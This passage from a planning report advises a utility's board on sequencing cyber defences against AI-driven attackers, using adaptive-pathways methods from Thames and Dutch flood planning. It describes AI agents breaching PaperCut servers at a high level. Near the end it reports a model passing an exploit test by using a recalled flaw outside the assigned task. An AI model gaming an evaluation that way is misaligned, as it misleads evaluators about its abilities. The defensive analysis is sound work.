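The package as a whole passes the test, but faster patching and retiring old systems fail when the board tests them on their own. Together they lose £0.9m in the slow future, which the other three parts make up for. Dropping them would cost the utility £7.35m in the jump. The board keeps both as low-regret measures, but it should know that it is partly paying for insurance against a jump.

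### Taking systems off the internet

Every PaperCut victim had a server that a stranger could reach. The attacker built target lists with Netlas, a service that scans the internet, so a server that Netlas could not detect would not have been on them. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that PaperCut told its customers to take their servers off the public internet immediately, even if they had noticed nothing suspicious. Customers who did so on 27 August acted four days before the AI campaign began.

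This measure also works against flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching cannot fix. NCSC New Zealand calls it one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits aimed at an organisation, especially for administrators' login pages, legacy systems and the equipment that runs physical plant. The main drawback is the inconvenience to remote staff and contractors, who have to connect through a company gateway. That gateway is itself on the internet, so it needs patching faster than anything else. Since early July, GreyNoise had seen the PaperCut attacker's address used against equipment from several makers of such gateways.

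The utility can change a firewall rule in minutes, but only for a system it knows about. An inventory stops no attack and would fail the test by itself, so the utility should test it together with the work it makes possible. Kocho's *Cybersecurity News* (2026) suggests comparing the organisation's own list of systems with what is reachable from outside, because any difference may be a forgotten system. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product, so when a flaw turns up in a common component, the utility can look up which of its products contain it.

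### Faster patching, and patches that break things

Patching was harder for PaperCut's customers. Researchers found a way around the first fix, so the company had to release a second (Batista, *PaperCut libera segundo patch após correção inicial falhar*, 2026). It made three emergency releases in all, which had to repair two faults in addition to the security flaws. The company published a fully tested version on 10 September (The Hacker News, *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws*, 2026). A cautious customer who waited for that version would have been vulnerable for two weeks, during which the AI campaign took place.

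The cautious customer does have reason to worry about updates, though. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update was a set of instructions for detecting attacks, not a patch in the usual sense, and it went even to customers who had chosen to run older versions of the software. A slow patching policy would not have protected them. The utility faces this risk from its security tools as well as from its patches.

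The board can include the risk of a bad update in the expected cost of faster patching. If there is a 10 per cent chance over three years of a bad update that costs £1m, this adds £0.1m. The loss in the slow future grows to £0.58m and the gain in the jump falls to £4.82m, so faster patching remains low-regret. The calculation would be very different if a bad update could stop the pumps.

The utility can therefore patch different systems at different speeds. It can patch internet-facing systems within hours, starting with a few machines where possible, and patch control systems at planned shutdowns after testing. If a patch looks doubtful, the utility can take the system offline until a better one is available. Taking a print server offline causes staff some inconvenience, but gaining two weeks for testing is worth it.

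The measures overlap, so together they save less than the sum of their separate savings. For example, a utility with few systems on the internet gains less from patching quickly. If the overlap halved the savings from patching, the utility would lose £0.84m in the slow future, still within the board's limit, and gain £1.86m if AI capability jumped.

Old patches matter as well. At some victims, the agents became domain administrators by exploiting two Windows flaws catalogued in 2021. Those organisations needed to find the machines they had left unpatched for years, rather than to patch within hours.

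### Retiring unsupported systems

Some systems get no patches because their makers no longer support them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that organisations would have to replace such technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. He recommended updating other systems automatically or, where that isn't possible, installing patches in order of risk.

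The utility's £0.6m pays only for replacing unsupported systems that face the internet. Industrial controllers can run for decades, and replacing all of them would cost far more and might require shutting down plants. Full replacement is a bet, because the money would be wasted if AI progress stalled. If a controller still works, it is cheaper to block all access to it from outside the control network.

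### Logins and backups

Phishing tricks people into typing their passwords into a fake page. A passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, prevents this because it works only with the genuine site. In 2019 Google and university researchers reported that codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks on Google accounts and 76 per cent of targeted ones. Physical security keys, which use the same principle as passkeys, stopped all attacks of both kinds. The study is old and covers one company's accounts, but the protection passkeys give does not depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the fake page.

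The cost of switching is also falling. According to Kocho, Microsoft made passkeys the default in Entra ID, its login system for organisations, on 1 September 2026, and will stop providing text-message and voice codes on 1 February 2027. If the utility uses Entra with text-message codes, it will have to change its logins anyway. The no-regret test should therefore count only the extra cost of passkeys over whatever the utility would otherwise do.

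Passkeys would have done little to keep the PaperCut agents out, because the flaws let them skip the login. Inside the network, the agents used password data stolen from the server's memory, which passkeys for ordinary staff do not necessarily protect. This is a reason to buy several basic defences rather than only the best one.

Backups shorten the recovery when an attacker locks or wipes the originals, but they do not stop the attack either. They have to be offline because attackers look for them. In the PaperCut attacker's library, GreyNoise found tools for extracting passwords from Veeam, a widely used backup product, though it does not say that the agents used them in this campaign. When the NotPetya malware wiped Maersk's network in 2017, the shipping company recovered its central directory of accounts from a server in Ghana that happened to be offline because of a power cut.

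"Tested" means the utility has restored a whole system from the backup and timed the process. The test takes staff time, and it should cover control system settings as well as office files. A backup does not stop a gang from extorting the utility by threatening to publish stolen customer records.

### Segmentation

Small changes could have made the networks attacked through PaperCut much safer. Sometimes the print software ran on the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts, or under a domain administrator's account, so the agents could add their own account to the list of administrators. Elsewhere, they found an administrator's login data in the print server's memory and reused it. Moving the print software to another machine, giving it an account with few rights and keeping administrators from logging in there would take a few days of work. These changes also help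 against ordinary crime, so they are no-regret measures.

Guarded crossings around the control systems are a much larger job. If the utility's second layer takes this form, buying it immediately is a bet, because it gains up to £7.0m over the basics alone but loses £8.0m in the slow future. The board also cannot be sure how well the crossings would hold, because the models that solved Zero Energy crossed between separate zones, though they did so on a network nobody was monitoring.

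Preparing to disconnect the control systems in an emergency is much cheaper, and might halve the extra loss while the utility waits for the second layer. Suppose the equipment, written procedure and rehearsal cost £0.2m. In the jump future, the measure would save £1.5m over a six-month wait, for a net gain of £1.3m. In the slow future it would waste £0.2m, a low regret for something the utility might need in other emergencies.

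State attackers make waiting riskier because their lag may be zero. IOActive cites the head of the NCSC as saying that 75 per cent of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the past year had links to hostile states. Australia's cyber agency says it is "no longer safe" to assume that attackers trail the strongest models by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. These warnings raise the value of the second layer in futures where the capability arrives, but it is still not a no-regret purchase because it saves nothing in the slow future.

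### Replaceable cryptography

Replaceable cryptography lets a system's owner change the encryption method without rebuilding the system. This would matter if somebody found a serious weakness in a widely used method or built a quantum computer powerful enough to break it. Today's criminals mostly steal passwords and exploit flaws in software, so the measure would save the utility almost nothing in the slow future.

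Moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break takes years. The NCSC's 2025 timetable gave organisations until 2028 to find out where they use cryptography and make a plan, until 2031 to convert the most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. A utility that waited until its current encryption was broken before starting would be years late.

The utility can add a clause to every new contract requiring that the supplier can change the encryption by a software update. This costs little when the utility is buying equipment anyway, and very little compared with replacing meters and controllers later. The utility can record where it uses cryptography in its software inventory. Replacing everything now is a gamble that would turn out badly if the new methods change again.

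### AI-assisted bug finding

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws before attackers do. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also describes using AI to detect attacks and respond automatically.

The benefit of AI bug finding depends on how many flaws an organisation can fix. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, official guidance is that it works only if the organisation has the staff and procedures to check, rank and repair what it finds. If a scan of the utility's customer website and scripts produces 200 reports, half of them false alarms, and the utility can repair five flaws a month, the repairs will take 20 months. A second scan would only lengthen the list. The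 guidance also recommends running the tool in a sealed test environment with few permissions, and checking the legal and security position before sending code to an outside provider.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubts that bug finding gives attackers or defenders a lasting lead. It argues that if both have comparable tools, the advantage moves to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insider threats and attacks on physical equipment. Attacks on equipment are worrying for a water company. But the company may have an edge in finding bugs in its own private code, because it can show the AI the source and an outside attacker usually cannot.

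The measure probably passes the test for a software company with thousands of customers, since fixing one flaw protects all of them. The utility writes little code, so it should start with a small trial on its internet-facing systems. The trial is low-regret as long as someone has time to fix the flaws it finds.

### The sorted list

The lead times below are rough estimates for the utility. Another organisation could put the same measures in different classes, particularly if it writes its own software or has no control systems.

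| Measure | What it does | Lead time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, and taking systems off the internet | Stops attacks on anything a stranger could reach | Minutes for a known system, weeks to find the others | No-regret |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops the use of tricked or stolen passwords | Weeks to months | No-regret |
| Tested offline backups | Shortens recovery | Weeks | No-regret |
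| Fewer privileges for servers | Slows the spread from one server to the network | Days to weeks | No-regret |
| Faster patching | Closes known flaws | Months to organise, then hours for each patch | Low-regret |
| Retiring unsupported systems that face the internet | Removes flaws that nobody will repair | Months | Low-regret |
| Emergency disconnection of control systems | Limits damage while the utility waits for stronger defences | Weeks | Low-regret |
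| Contract terms for replaceable cryptography | Makes a later change cheaper | None for new purchases | Low-regret |
| Small trial of AI bug finding | Finds flaws in the utility's own code | Weeks | Low-regret |
| Retainer for the second layer | Secures delivery in six months | None | Low-regret |
| Second layer around the control systems | Contains intruders | Six months | Bet |
| Replacing all old controllers or all cryptography now | Removes weaknesses that attackers may not use for years | Years | Bet |

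All five of the Five Eyes actions fall in the first two classes. Reducing the attack surface, strengthening identity controls and preparing for incidents pass the strict test in the utility's figures, while faster patching and dealing with legacy systems narrowly fail it. This is roughly what one would expect from advice meant for every organisation, since few governments would tell a small firm to spend heavily on a defence it might not need. A utility that follows the advice exactly therefore ends up with something close to the Basics plan, which has a regret of £7.0m in the jump. The agencies say defence in depth is essential, but a board still has to work out how much depth to buy and when, and some of the bets can wait for a signal.

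### Why so few organisations have done the basics

Even if these measures will pay for themselves in every future, they may not have done so until recently, which could explain why so many organisations have gone without them. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Horne, the NCSC's head, as saying that "for decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap". He explains that neglect used to cost little because attackers did not find most of the weaknesses. In the test, this means that s was small.

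Many homeowners do not install insulation that would apparently pay for itself, and some economists suspect that the calculations leave out disruption and the owner's time. Security advice may have the same fault, because the price of a measure does not include the burden on an engineer who has to patch overnight or a contractor who can no longer log in from home. If the utility's staff have put off a measure for years, the board should ask them why before it accepts the calculation.

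The benefits of a security measure can also go to people other than the buyer. A breach at the utility harms customers who have no say in its security budget, so a measure could be worth its cost to society as a whole and still look like a loss to the company. In such cases, regulation or subsidised help may do more than a better cost-benefit analysis.

### When a good purchase crowds out a better one

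Suppose the utility can spend only £4m before a jump. The basics cost £3m, which leaves enough for one of two £1m offers. A training programme would save £0.03m a month in every future, or £1.08m over three years, so it passes the test by £0.08m. The retainer fails because it does nothing in the slow future.

If the board buys the training and a jump comes, it has to queue for the second layer. With a lead time of twelve months, its total cost is £20.5m, compared with £18.6m under Triggered. In the slow future, the training leaves the board £1.1m better off than the retainer would. The board therefore risks £1.9m by choosing the training, which is the no-regret measure, and £1.1m by choosing the retainer, which is the low-regret one. Under the rule of smallest maximum regret, the retainer is the better choice.

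The test shows only whether a measure is better than doing nothing, and the £1m could always be spent on something else. The board should use the test to make a shortlist and then compare whole plans, as it did with Basics and Triggered.

Low-regret measures need the same care because their small costs add up. In the slow future, the utility loses £0.48m on patching, £0.42m on retiring old systems, £1m on the retainer and another £1m if it pays for early design of the second layer. Each loss is within the board's limit, but together they come to £2.9m.

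Engineers' time can be scarcer than money. If the same engineers have to speed up patching and design the second layer, hurrying one job delays the other, and each month of delay costs £0.5m once the capability arrives.

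## Mapping the sequence of measures

Besides a list of sound purchases, the utility's board needs to know what to buy first and which purchases would get in the way of later ones. Adaptive pathways is a method for planning the order of measures without committing to dates. Haasnoot and colleagues divide it into ten steps, from describing the situation to monitoring the finished plan. They tried it on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores river water for dry summers.

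### From a goal to a map

Planners begin with a goal precise enough that everyone can see when a measure no longer meets it. For the IJsselmeer, the goal was no floods for 100 years, no harm to nature and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. The existing system looked likely to meet this goal for roughly 30 years, so the region would need further measures after that but had time to choose them.

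The planners then list possible measures and estimate each one's tipping point and the year it would arrive, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the measure's sell-by date. A small rise in the lake's level, which the existing dikes and sluices could handle, would be enough until 2050 or 2060. A larger rise would be enough until between 2070 and 2090. The largest would last beyond 2100, but it would cost more and do more harm to wildlife and shipping. Rough dates are good enough to draw a map, such as an estimate of 50 years with a range of 40 to 60.

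The next step is to work out which measures can follow which. Starting with the largest measure makes little sense, because the region can still build it later and may never need it. Some measures also rule out others. If the government protected the shores by installing huge pumps and holding the lake at its present level, it would give up the chance to raise the lake and store more water.

The result looks like a metro map. Each measure is a coloured line running along a time axis. The line has stations where planners can switch to another measure, and it ends in a terminal at the measure's tipping point. All complete routes meet the goal, so planners choose between them using a scorecard of costs and side effects.

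People will disagree about the best route. Haasnoot and colleagues drew three: one for someone who trusts government to control the water, one for someone who puts nature and fairness first, and one for someone who relies on markets and new technology. The routes overlapped in parts, and all three people could accept the first short-term step, using water more efficiently. The parties still have to argue about the decisions where the routes separate.

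Finally, the planners decide which measures to take now and how to keep later ones possible. The level of the IJsselmeer will not need to rise much before about 2080, but building rules could already prevent construction that would make a higher level impossible. When a sluice is due for replacement, the government can install one that would also work at a higher or lower lake level.

### Useful life and lock-in

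A measure lasts until it reaches its tipping point, so its useful life depends on how fast conditions change. A flood wall with 60 cm to spare lasts 100 years if the water rises by 6 mm a year and 50 years if it rises by 12 mm. The Dutch map therefore has two time axes under the same tipping points, one for moderate climate change and one for a warmer scenario.

The wording of the goal can matter as much as the speed of change. Newer model results showed that the Dutch map suited a much stricter standard of one shortage in 100 years. Under the original goal of one in ten years, the existing system would last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues add that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose, which makes it hard to tell when a measure has failed.

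Lock-in happens when an early choice makes a later measure impossible or far too expensive. Building houses on land needed to widen a dike can cause it, as can building a structure too weak to be raised later. Avoiding lock-in usually adds an initial cost, such as paying for stronger foundations or leaving land empty, and the planner has to weigh that cost against the value of an option that nobody may use.

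### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind protects London from flooding. Its main structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates that operators raise when a high tide or storm surge threatens the city. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning for the rest of the century. Its *TE2100 Plan* (2012) covers 330 km of walls, embankments, barriers and gates, which protect 1.25 million people.

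Its planners expected the sea in the estuary to rise by between 20 and 90 cm over a century. They could not exclude 2 m if the polar ice melted quickly, although they thought this highly unlikely. For their most severe test, they included storm surges and raised the highest water level by 2.7 m. Research with the Met Office, the national weather service, had allowed them to lower this figure from 4.2 m. London could cope with 2.7 m without a barrage that shut out the tide altogether, so they dropped that option.

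The agency decided against building once for the worst case because of the cost and the environmental damage, and because London would have expensive defences it didn't need if the sea rose slowly. It chose to act in stages, each time before the risk of flooding exceeded a set level. Four routes remained: improving the existing defences, storing surge water on marshes, building a new barrier, and building a barrier with locks.

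Whichever route London eventually took, the best course until 2070 was to maintain and improve its existing defences. The agency could therefore plan to spend £1.5bn in the first 25 years and £1.8bn in the next 15 without knowing which of the final schemes, which would cost £6bn to £7bn, would follow. To keep the routes open, it asked local planners to reserve land and recommended foundations that could carry higher walls later.

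The tipping point of the Thames Barrier depends on how often its gates close, not on its height. According to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, operators should close the gates no more than about 50 times a year on average, because they need time to maintain them. As the sea rises, they have to close the gates more often. Higher walls upstream let them leave the gates open at higher tides, which makes the barrier last longer.

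The agency watches ten indicators:

- mean sea level
- the height of surge tides
- peak river flows
- the condition of the defences
- how often the barriers close and how reliable they are
- the amount and value of development on the floodplain
- erosion
- the area of mudflat and saltmarsh
- land-use planning
- public attitudes to flood risk

The Environment Agency can bring a measure forward if an indicator changes faster than expected, or delay it if the indicator changes more slowly. If the difference is large, the agency can switch to another route. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

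The first full update came in 2023. The table below uses the dates in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise the defences downstream | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Decide what replaces or extends the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
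| Have the new arrangement working | by 2070 | by 2070 |
| Options still open | all, with two favourites | all, with no favourite |

The upstream deadline moved because Brand and Haigh's simulation of future closures showed that the barrier would approach its limit earlier than the agency had thought. The simulation combined sea-level rise with storm surges, river flows, forecast accuracy and tidal cycles that peak every few years. The limit stayed at 50 closures, and the agency could change the dates without designing a new plan.

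The date for replacing the barrier may also move. Its designers had expected it to last until 2030, and the agency later extended this to 2070. In August 2026 the IET, a professional body for engineers, relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials expect to replace it between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20bn. Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes the earlier date to the gates being used more often than the agency anticipated.

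An earlier tipping point also requires an earlier decision. The 2023 plan allows 30 years between choosing a scheme and putting it into operation. If London needs the new barrier between 2050 and 2060, the same allowance puts the decision between 2020 and 2030, so the 2040 deadline would be at least ten years late. Even with the 20 years allowed in 2012, the decision would fall between 2030 and 2040.

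### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme grew out of a commission that the Dutch government appointed in 2007, and it has its own law. Its first chair, Wim Kuijken, described the approach as keeping options open and avoiding lock-in. Its scenarios include a sea-level rise of 35 to 85 cm by 2100 and a population of 12 to 24 million.

The Thames plan has one main aim, to prevent tidal flooding, and most of its routes depend on one structure. The Dutch programme has to prevent floods and secure fresh water in several regions, and a choice in one region can close a route in another. If engineers send more of the Rhine's water to the IJsselmeer, for example, less is left to keep salt water away from the intake at Gouda, which supplies the west of the country. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that a pathways map works best when planners can reduce their aims to one.

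### Evidence and objections

There is little direct evidence that adaptive plans do better in practice. Haasnoot and colleagues cite the planning researcher James Dewar's argument that nobody can prove a planning method's worth by watching one plan without a competing plan alongside it. London has only one plan for its estuary, so that comparison is not possible there. The test by Haasnoot and colleagues was a simplified case that relied on expert judgement because no fast model of the delta existed. They also cite research that found adaptive plans effective in computer experiments.

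The Thames plan has at least remained usable after a large change in its dates, and the agency avoided paying early for a barrage that it no longer needs. But London is still at the stage of measures common to all the routes. Paying for an expensive switch on time will be harder, and no government has had to do that yet.

Some critics think London is already leaving it too late. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke told PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* that she would prefer a decision before 2040, because the original barrier took 31 years to build after the flood that prompted it. A review for the mayor found that only 9 of the 126 km of defences upstream were high enough to last beyond 2050, according to Today in the Markets. A plan that shows how long a decision can wait is useful to planners, but it also lets a government short of money justify waiting until the last moment,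 which nobody can identify exactly in advance.

Indicators can also mislead. In the winter of 2013/14 the Thames Barrier reached its limit of 50 closures for the first time, but 38 of the first 43 closures were to hold back the tide so that a swollen river could drain, and only five were against tidal flooding (Carbon Brief, *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans*, 2014). Someone who looked only at the total might have blamed the sea for the record number. Haasnoot and colleagues prefer to watch gradual changes such as sea level and land use, because extremes vary so much from year to year that a trend can stay hidden for decades.

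The published method gives little help with the first steps. Pei and colleagues reviewed descriptions of adaptive pathways and similar approaches and found that they list what a planner needs but offer little guidance on how to produce it efficiently. A map can also show a route as open when a landowner, supplier or regulator has good reasons to block it.

### The utility's map

The utility's own map needs a goal that a measure can fail to meet. Suppose the board decides that water and power must keep flowing during any cyber attack, and that the office must be working again within a week. Each measure's tipping point below is the capability attackers would need to defeat it. The measures' lives are counted from December 2026, and all figures are illustrative.

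| Measure | Tipping point: attackers can... | Useful life | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | break into exposed systems automatically, faster than staff can patch them | None left | Basics, or manual operation in an emergency |
| Basics | get from one staff login to the pump controls without human help, on a network that nobody watches | 0 to 11 months | Second layer, or manual operation |
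| Second layer | cross into the control systems before the people watching the alarms can stop them | 6 months to 5 years | Full rebuild of the network, or manual operation |
| Manual operation with networks disconnected | reach the equipment physically, through an insider or through an infected laptop | Weeks, because staff tire | Return to the second layer or the rebuilt network |

The PaperCut campaign in August 2026 showed that attackers already have the ability in the first row. The Zero Energy tests are the closest evidence for the basics. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a comparable network by itself in a simulation, so the remaining life of the basics is roughly the attacker lag. If the lag AISI measured holds, that life ends between March and June 2027. A second layer ordered in December 2026 would be ready in June, at the end of that period. With a lag of twelve months, the utility could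 wait until May 2027 to order. The basics may last longer, because nobody was watching the simulated network.

The range for the second layer comes from a guess about its strength. Suppose the utility's security testers think an expert would need about 200 hours to get through the guarded crossings unnoticed. In the spring, the best models solved AISI's longest exercise, at 12 hours, and four doublings would bring them to 192 hours. At one doubling every 1.5 months, the fast end of the range for AI progress, this would take six months. At one every 12 months, it would take four years, or five with an attacker lag of a year. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, with a lag of six months, gives about two years.

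In the fastest case, the second layer would reach its tipping point in the month it started working, because it takes six months to install. The board should therefore plan what follows the second layer before buying it, and the twelve-month network rebuild would have to start at the same time.

Misjudging the strength of the crossings matters less than misjudging the speed of progress. If the true figure were 400 hours, the second layer would last one more doubling, or 1.5 to 12 months longer. This holds only while progress is fairly smooth, because a large enough jump could carry attackers past two tipping points at once.

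All the routes start with the basics. The directors can then buy the second layer early, at the risk of paying for something they did not need, or wait and rely on manual operation to cover the gap if the second layer is late. Waiting costs much less, but crews would have to drive to pumping stations and turn valves by hand, repairs elsewhere would slow down, and the utility could probably not keep it up for six months. Manual operation is most useful as an emergency measure on any route, lasting a few weeks.

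Some ordinary business decisions would remove routes from this map:

- **A ten-year contract with one supplier.** Suppose a company offers to run the control systems remotely at a discount of £0.2m a year, on condition that the utility uses only its equipment and keeps its connection open. The utility could then neither bring in another contractor for the second layer nor disconnect. Over three years it would save £0.6m, but in the jump future it would be stuck with the basics and pay £3m more than under the Triggered plan.
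- **Removing hand controls.** New valves without handwheels are cheaper to buy, and a smaller night shift saves wages. After a few years, nobody would be able to run the plants by hand.
- **Shared accounts.** If the office and the control systems use the same set of Windows accounts, an intruder who takes over the office owns both, and separating them later makes the second layer slower and more expensive.

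The utility can keep the routes open by negotiating a right to leave the contract if the threat changes, keeping the handwheels, and having crews run one plant by hand for a day each year. It can also pay for early design of the second layer.

### Why these tipping points are hard to locate

Engineers can measure a flood wall and the water in the same unit, but knowing the height of the wall has not always made people cautious. On Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, people described the 1902 defences as "practically invulnerable". Engineers have since raised them twice, and they are now level with the eaves of a pub behind them.

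Attackers' ability has no such unit. Hours of expert work are the best substitute so far, but Irregular found that its predictions of difficulty barely matched what GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. An exercise that takes an expert 200 hours may contain one step that a model cannot do, or none. The utility would also be comparing models' performance on someone else's test network with the defences on its own network.

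The strength of the utility's defences can also change overnight. A mistake in a router's settings gave the models in Zero Energy an easier way in, and a contractor who plugs in a modem could do the same at a pumping station. Unlike a flood, which leaves a high-water mark, an intruder who turned back may leave no trace of how close they came. Attackers also choose where to test the defences.

Tipping points in flood defence can also depend on how people use a structure. According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, Haigh estimated that the Thames Barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if operators kept closing it for river floods. He was fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if they stopped doing so, forecast the tides better and raised the walls in London. The second layer likewise depends on whether somebody answers the alarms at night.

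The utility can at least measure where it stands today by hiring testers, giving them a staff login and the strongest models available, and recording how far they get towards the pump controls and how long it takes. If they reach the controls, the basics have passed their tipping point, regardless of where the map puts it. If they fail after a week, the basics still hold against that model and that team, and the utility should repeat the test when a stronger model comes out.

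## Setting the trigger points

The utility's map shows which measure comes next, but the board also needs to know when to order it. If the directors wait until attackers can defeat the basics, the second layer will arrive at least six months late. The trigger point must be early enough to allow time for both the decision and the installation.

### A rule for the trigger value

The rule is to act while the time left still covers deciding and installing. Suppose the utility watches the time horizon of the strongest AI models, which doubles every D months. The tipping point K is the time horizon at which an attacker's model would get through the present defences. If the best model today has a time horizon of H, the strongest models will reach K in D × log₂(K/H) months. Attackers will hold a model of that strength G months later, where G is the attacker lag. The utility needs d months to decide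 and L months to install, so it is in time as long as:

D × log₂(K/H) + G ≥ L + d

The largest H that meets this condition is the trigger value:

K × 2^(−(L + d − G)/D)

Suppose the basic defences would fail against AI with a time horizon of 16 expert-hours, the second layer takes six months to install, and the board needs two months to decide. The table gives the trigger values in hours.

| Doubling time | No attacker lag | Lag of 4 months |
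|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 4.7 months | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| 4 months | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The two longer doubling times are AISI's estimates from before the spring of 2026. AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4 months from METR's software tests after including Claude Mythos Preview.

These trigger values are illustrative because the real indicator stopped being useful in May 2026, when AISI's exercises proved too easy for the newest models. By then, Mythos Preview had solved a 12-hour exercise on every attempt, a result above every value in the table. A utility that had started its two months of deliberation in April would get its second layer in December.

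The board can also check the two columns against each other. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months and open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. The best open-weight model should then reach 4.9 hours on the same day the best closed model reaches 8.9 hours, so the utility can use either event as its trigger. If one happens well before the other, the lag has changed and the board should recalculate the triggers.

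A month of deliberation uses up as much warning time as a month of building work. If the board approved the spending in advance, the trigger would rise from 4.9 hours to 6.6, and the utility could watch for two more months before committing £8m. Early design work would cut the lead time to three months and raise the trigger from 4.9 hours to 7.7, with the board still taking two months to decide.

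Overestimating the doubling time costs more than underestimating it. Suppose the board trusts the 8-month figure, assumes no lag and waits for 8.0 hours. If the true doubling time is 4.7 months, the second layer starts working 3.3 months too late, which costs about £1.7m in the running example. If the board assumes 4 months and the true figure is 8, the layer is ready eight months early. That costs nothing extra as long as the capability arrives, because the price is the same either way.

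At the fast end of the range for AI progress, a doubling every 1.5 months, the trigger with no lag falls to 24 minutes, not far above the 16 minutes Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached in September 2025. Setting the trigger that low amounts to buying the second layer immediately, so the method helps only if progress is slow enough to leave time to watch the indicator. A jump in capability can also carry the indicator past the trigger in a single step.

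### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers use the same rule to decide when to replace encryption. In the mathematician Michele Mosca's version, x is the number of years some information must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody builds a quantum computer that can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, the owner is already too late to protect some of that information.

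The time data must stay secret, x, matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Suppose the utility must keep the layout of its control network secret for ten years and finishes converting its encryption in 2035, the NCSC's deadline. A message sent just before the conversion must stay secret until 2045, so it is safe only if nobody builds such a computer before then.

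For the pumps, x is zero, because an attacker cannot use a future model to break into the utility in the past. If y is the time to decide and install, and z is the time until attackers reach the tipping point, Mosca's test and the trigger rule are the same. However, Mosca's test requires a date for the tipping point, and experts disagree about that date. The trigger rule instead uses something the utility can watch, but the planner has to assume how fast it grows.

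### How long a signal takes to stand out

A board that relies on a doubling time needs to know how quickly it would notice if that time changed. In 2012, the climate researchers Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton studied a similar question, estimating when warming in different regions would become distinguishable from natural temperature swings. They found that this happens several decades sooner in the tropics than in the middle latitudes, where temperatures vary more from year to year.

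In 2014, Haigh and colleagues artificially extended tide records to 2100 and calculated when an acceleration in sea-level rise would first pass a statistical test. They found that the best way to detect it sooner was to understand the natural swings in sea level that last years or decades, and subtract them.

The more readings scatter around a trend, the more of them a planner needs to tell the trend from chance. Statisticians commonly look for a slope at least twice its standard error. If readings scatter by σ around a straight line that rises by b per reading, the slope reaches that level after roughly 3.6 × (σ/b)^(2/3) readings. With a scatter of 30 mm and a rise of 3 mm a year, a planner needs about 17 yearly readings. Halving the scatter cuts this to about 11.

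The utility's own attack records have the same problem over a shorter period. If the monthly number of serious break-in attempts varies by about 10 and rises by one a month, the security team needs 17 months to be confident of the rise. That is more than twice as long as it takes to decide on the second layer and install it.

Although AI progress is much faster than sea-level rise, there are few measurements of it. Even if testers had a new best model to measure every month, and the results scattered around the trend by half a doubling, they would need about 12 months to tell a doubling time of 4.7 months from one of 8. AISI had far fewer models than that.

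The board therefore should not wait for statistical proof that progress has sped up, because that would take many readings. It can set the trigger level using the fastest doubling time that the evidence has not ruled out, and act when one trustworthy reading reaches that level. One reading can also reveal a large jump, but only after the jump has happened.

### Comparing the signposts

AISI's time horizon no longer works for the strongest models, so the utility has to choose other signposts. A useful signpost moves early, moves because the danger has changed, and keeps working as AI improves. It should also be hard to game, so that nobody can easily change the reading without changing the danger.

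| Signpost | How early | How reliable | Saturation and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official evaluations | Before release, or up to a few months after | Good on the model, weaker on defended networks | Tests run out quickly |
| Developers' declared thresholds | Weeks before release | Rests on private evidence and judgement | Developers can redefine them or stay silent |
| Open-weight releases | No warning, because attackers can download at once | Good | Developers can train hacking skill down, and others may restore it |
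| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Once attackers use the skill | Measures real attackers, but moves for other reasons too | Approaches zero and then tells defenders little |
| Observed attacks | Months late | Good evidence that attacks happen, poor evidence of how many | Attackers hide, and security sellers have reason to exaggerate |
| Insurers' prices | A year or more late | Mixes losses with competition between insurers | Hard to game, but hard to interpret |

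Official evaluations become too easy because testers build them for the models they already know. Developers' own tests have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company retired the two tests it had used for its lower level of cyber risk because models had saturated them. It added a new test, SRE-Bench, with 262 tasks in which a model must work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 per cent of them within four attempts.

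Scores can also be too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI concluded that such recall may have inflated the score, and built a replacement test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On another public test, a faulty grading program lowered scores.

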